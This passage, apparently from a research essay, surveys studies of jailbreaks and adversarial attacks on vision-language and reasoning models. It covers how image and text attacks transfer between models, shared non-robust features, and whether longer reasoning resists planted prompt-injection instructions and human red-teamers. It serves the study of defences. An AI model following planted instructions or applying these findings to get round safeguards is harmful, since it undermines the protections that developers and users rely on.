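The conjecture's game doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of weakness. Attackers can only send inputs, including images, and two networks that always give the same answers count as the same defender. The failed image jailbreaks are therefore failures to transfer. They resemble the example with N models, each with its own weakness, where a private second model gave the defender a defence.

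The same idea might work here. A company could secretly run a second, dissimilar model and flag every request that one model refuses and the other answers. An image made for the published model alone would usually make the two models disagree. The second model would have to stay secret, because Schaeffer and colleagues could jailbreak eight known models at once in about as many steps as they needed for one model. So if image jailbreaks never transferred between dissimilar models, that would point towards a defence rather than a counterexample to the conjecture.

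Text attacks transfer more readily, but unevenly. Gupta and colleagues made text jailbreaks against two of 16 vision-language models at a time, then tried them on the other 14 without any image. A single attack's success rate ranged from 0 to 100 per cent across the targets, and tended to be higher on models built on the same language model as the two it was made against.

### How far is this from a transferable attack?

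A transferable attack must work against every defender, so its lowest success rate matters more than its average.

| Attack | Targets | Highest rate | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong image attack tested by Wang and colleagues | 12 | 99% | 61% |
| Image attack by Nie and colleagues | 24 | 96% | 49% |
| Text attack by Gupta and colleagues | 14 | 100% | 0% |

Testing more models can only lower the last column, and the formal definition covers defenders that no benchmark includes. Because the attacker's procedure is fixed first, the defender can be designed with full knowledge of it. For example, the defender could use the same procedure to generate thousands of altered images and train on them with the correct answers. The models in these experiments were finished before the attack, and few of their developers had prepared for it.

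The transfer rates also don't measure whether a detector could flag the altered images. If a company trained one that flagged most of the altered images and few natural ones, the attack would fail the formal test even with a transfer rate of 100 per cent.

The experiments with chosen errors require more than the definition does in one respect, because they look for a match with the attacker's chosen picture. The error rate is closer to what the definition measures. When Nie and colleagues asked six commercial models questions about images, altering the images cut average accuracy from 61 to 16 per cent, which raised the error rate from 39 to 84 per cent.

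A task with a transferable attack would be expected to show a high transfer rate, but a high rate doesn't prove that such an attack exists, because an untested defender might answer correctly or flag the inputs. A low rate shows that one attack failed on certain models, and a better attack may succeed. Refuting the conjecture for a task would require proving both that no attack transfers to every defender and that the task has no defence. No number of successful attacks on existing models can prove that a task has no defence.

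### Shared features or more computation?

Models for the same task often learn from similar data, which may give them similar weaknesses. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed that classifiers rely partly on non-robust features. These patterns, which people may not notice, help predict the correct answer on natural images, but an attacker can reverse them with tiny changes.

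In the main experiment of "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", researchers slightly altered photographs so that a classifier gave a chosen wrong answer. They labelled each photograph with that wrong answer and trained a new classifier on the result. To a person, the training set would look mislabelled, with cats labelled as dogs, for example. Yet the new classifier did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the chosen class. Architectures that learned more from these patterns were also more vulnerable to attacks transferred from another model.

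*Beyond Boundaries* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a survey of transferable attacks, likewise attributes transfer to models with similar training data drawing similar boundaries between classes. But shared data do not guarantee transfer. Two accurate models trained on Tramèr and colleagues' altered digit images used different features, and attacks did not transfer between them.

Unlike the attackers in the theorem for classification, the attackers in these experiments don't have far more computing resources than the defenders, so the other possible explanation doesn't apply here. Nie and colleagues made each image in 300 steps on three surrogates that others had trained and released. Even with the computation used to train those surrogates, the total is very probably a small fraction of what a company uses to train a leading commercial model.

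More computation also doesn't reliably improve transfer. The basic attack on ResNet-50 transferred less well with ten steps than with one, and the image jailbreaks of Schaeffer and colleagues did not transfer even after much longer optimisation. A better search method did help image attacks transfer.

An attacker can spend hundreds of steps on an image that the target examines once, but this isn't the advantage the theorem requires, because the theorem also counts the defender's training. The public-key task has a transferable attack that even small attackers can run, but this is because of the task's structure, not the attacker's size. Shared features are also a structural explanation for transfer, and they fit the experiments much better than the attacker's size does. They explain transfer between models that people actually train, but it remains open whether a defender within the same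 size limit could avoid those features.

### More computation after the attack

In experiments, language models became more robust when they reasoned for longer. This was one reason Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss studied active defences, which do further computation after receiving the attacker's input.

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022), by Francesco Croce and colleagues, re-examined earlier defences for image classifiers that adjust the model or the input when a new image arrives. Under suitable attacks, none improved significantly on ordinary fixed models, and some made the underlying model weaker and slower. A related defence in the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues tries to remove an attacker's changes before the image is classified. Most attacks fooled it less than half the time, but the strong recent attack succeeded 89 per cent of the time.

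*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) varied how long two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, worked on each reply, without training them against the attacks. In some tests, the model had to solve arithmetic problems or answer questions from a web page while the attacker planted misleading instructions in part of the text. In most of these tests, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning gave little protection against attackers who rephrased harmful requests until it was debatable whether an answer would break the rules.

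A test with 40 human attackers comes closest to an active defence, where attackers can practise only on the published model. The attackers looked for prompts that made o1-preview violate its policies at five levels of reasoning, and needed an average of 11 attempts at the lowest level and 23 at the highest. The researchers then tried the successful prompts at the other levels. Prompts found at lower levels worked only 19 per cent of the time at the highest level. Most of this drop had occurred by the middle level, where the success rate was 21 per cent. Attackers who could practise at the highest level still succeeded there, so longer reasoning increased the number of attempts they needed but did not prevent attacks.

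*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 smaller open models with reasoning limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words). With more reasoning, the model QwQ-32B ignored planted instructions about 75 per cent of the time, up from 35 per cent. Longer reasoning made little difference to how often models refused harmful requests.

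The effect reversed when Wu and colleagues looked for harmful content in the reasoning itself. By this measure, another model, R1-Qwen-14B, became less robust to planted instructions as its reasoning grew longer, falling from about 90 per cent to below 20 per cent. Some decline is expected, because each additional token could be harmful. If each token carried an independent risk of one in 10,000, the chance of at least one harmful token would be 1 per cent after 100 tokens and 80 per cent after 16,000.

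How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants a secret succeeds if it appears anywhere in the visible reasoning, but that isn't enough for one who wants to change the final answer. Hiding the reasoning doesn't help if the model can act while it reasons. In a simulation of models that could call outside tools, one model's robustness fell from 100 to about 87 per cent as its reasoning got longer. An active defence has no such weakness, because it is defined only in terms of the final answers and the flags.

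For images, the benefit of more reasoning seems to depend on how robust the model already is. Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 on 200 altered images, and even with the most reasoning, the attack's success rate fell only from 46 to 39 per cent. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) used the same images to compare three related models with different amounts of adversarial training.

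| Adversarial training | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 44.5% |
| Light | 56% | 65.5% |
| Extensive | 62% | 73% |

McDonald and colleagues found a statistically significant benefit only for the two adversarially trained models. But the gains in the first two rows differ by only six images out of 200, so this test alone is weak evidence that robust models benefit more.

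A stronger attack, which used the models' weights, showed a clearer difference. The additional computation in this test came from repeating a defensive instruction in the prompt. Five repetitions raised the average number of steps the attacker needed from 25 to 63 for the model with extensive training, but only from 6 to 7 for the model with none. Nie and colleagues also found no reliable benefit from reasoning in GPT-5.5, a commercial model. Their attack succeeded 64 per cent of the time without reasoning and 70 per cent with a high level of reasoning.

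One of McDonald and colleagues' examples suggests why reasoning may fail on images. They showed an altered picture of a water bird to the model without adversarial training, and it described the picture as an abstract image of a person swimming. They then gave this description, which contained no information about the bird, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It chose "seashore" as the best label both with and without extended reasoning.
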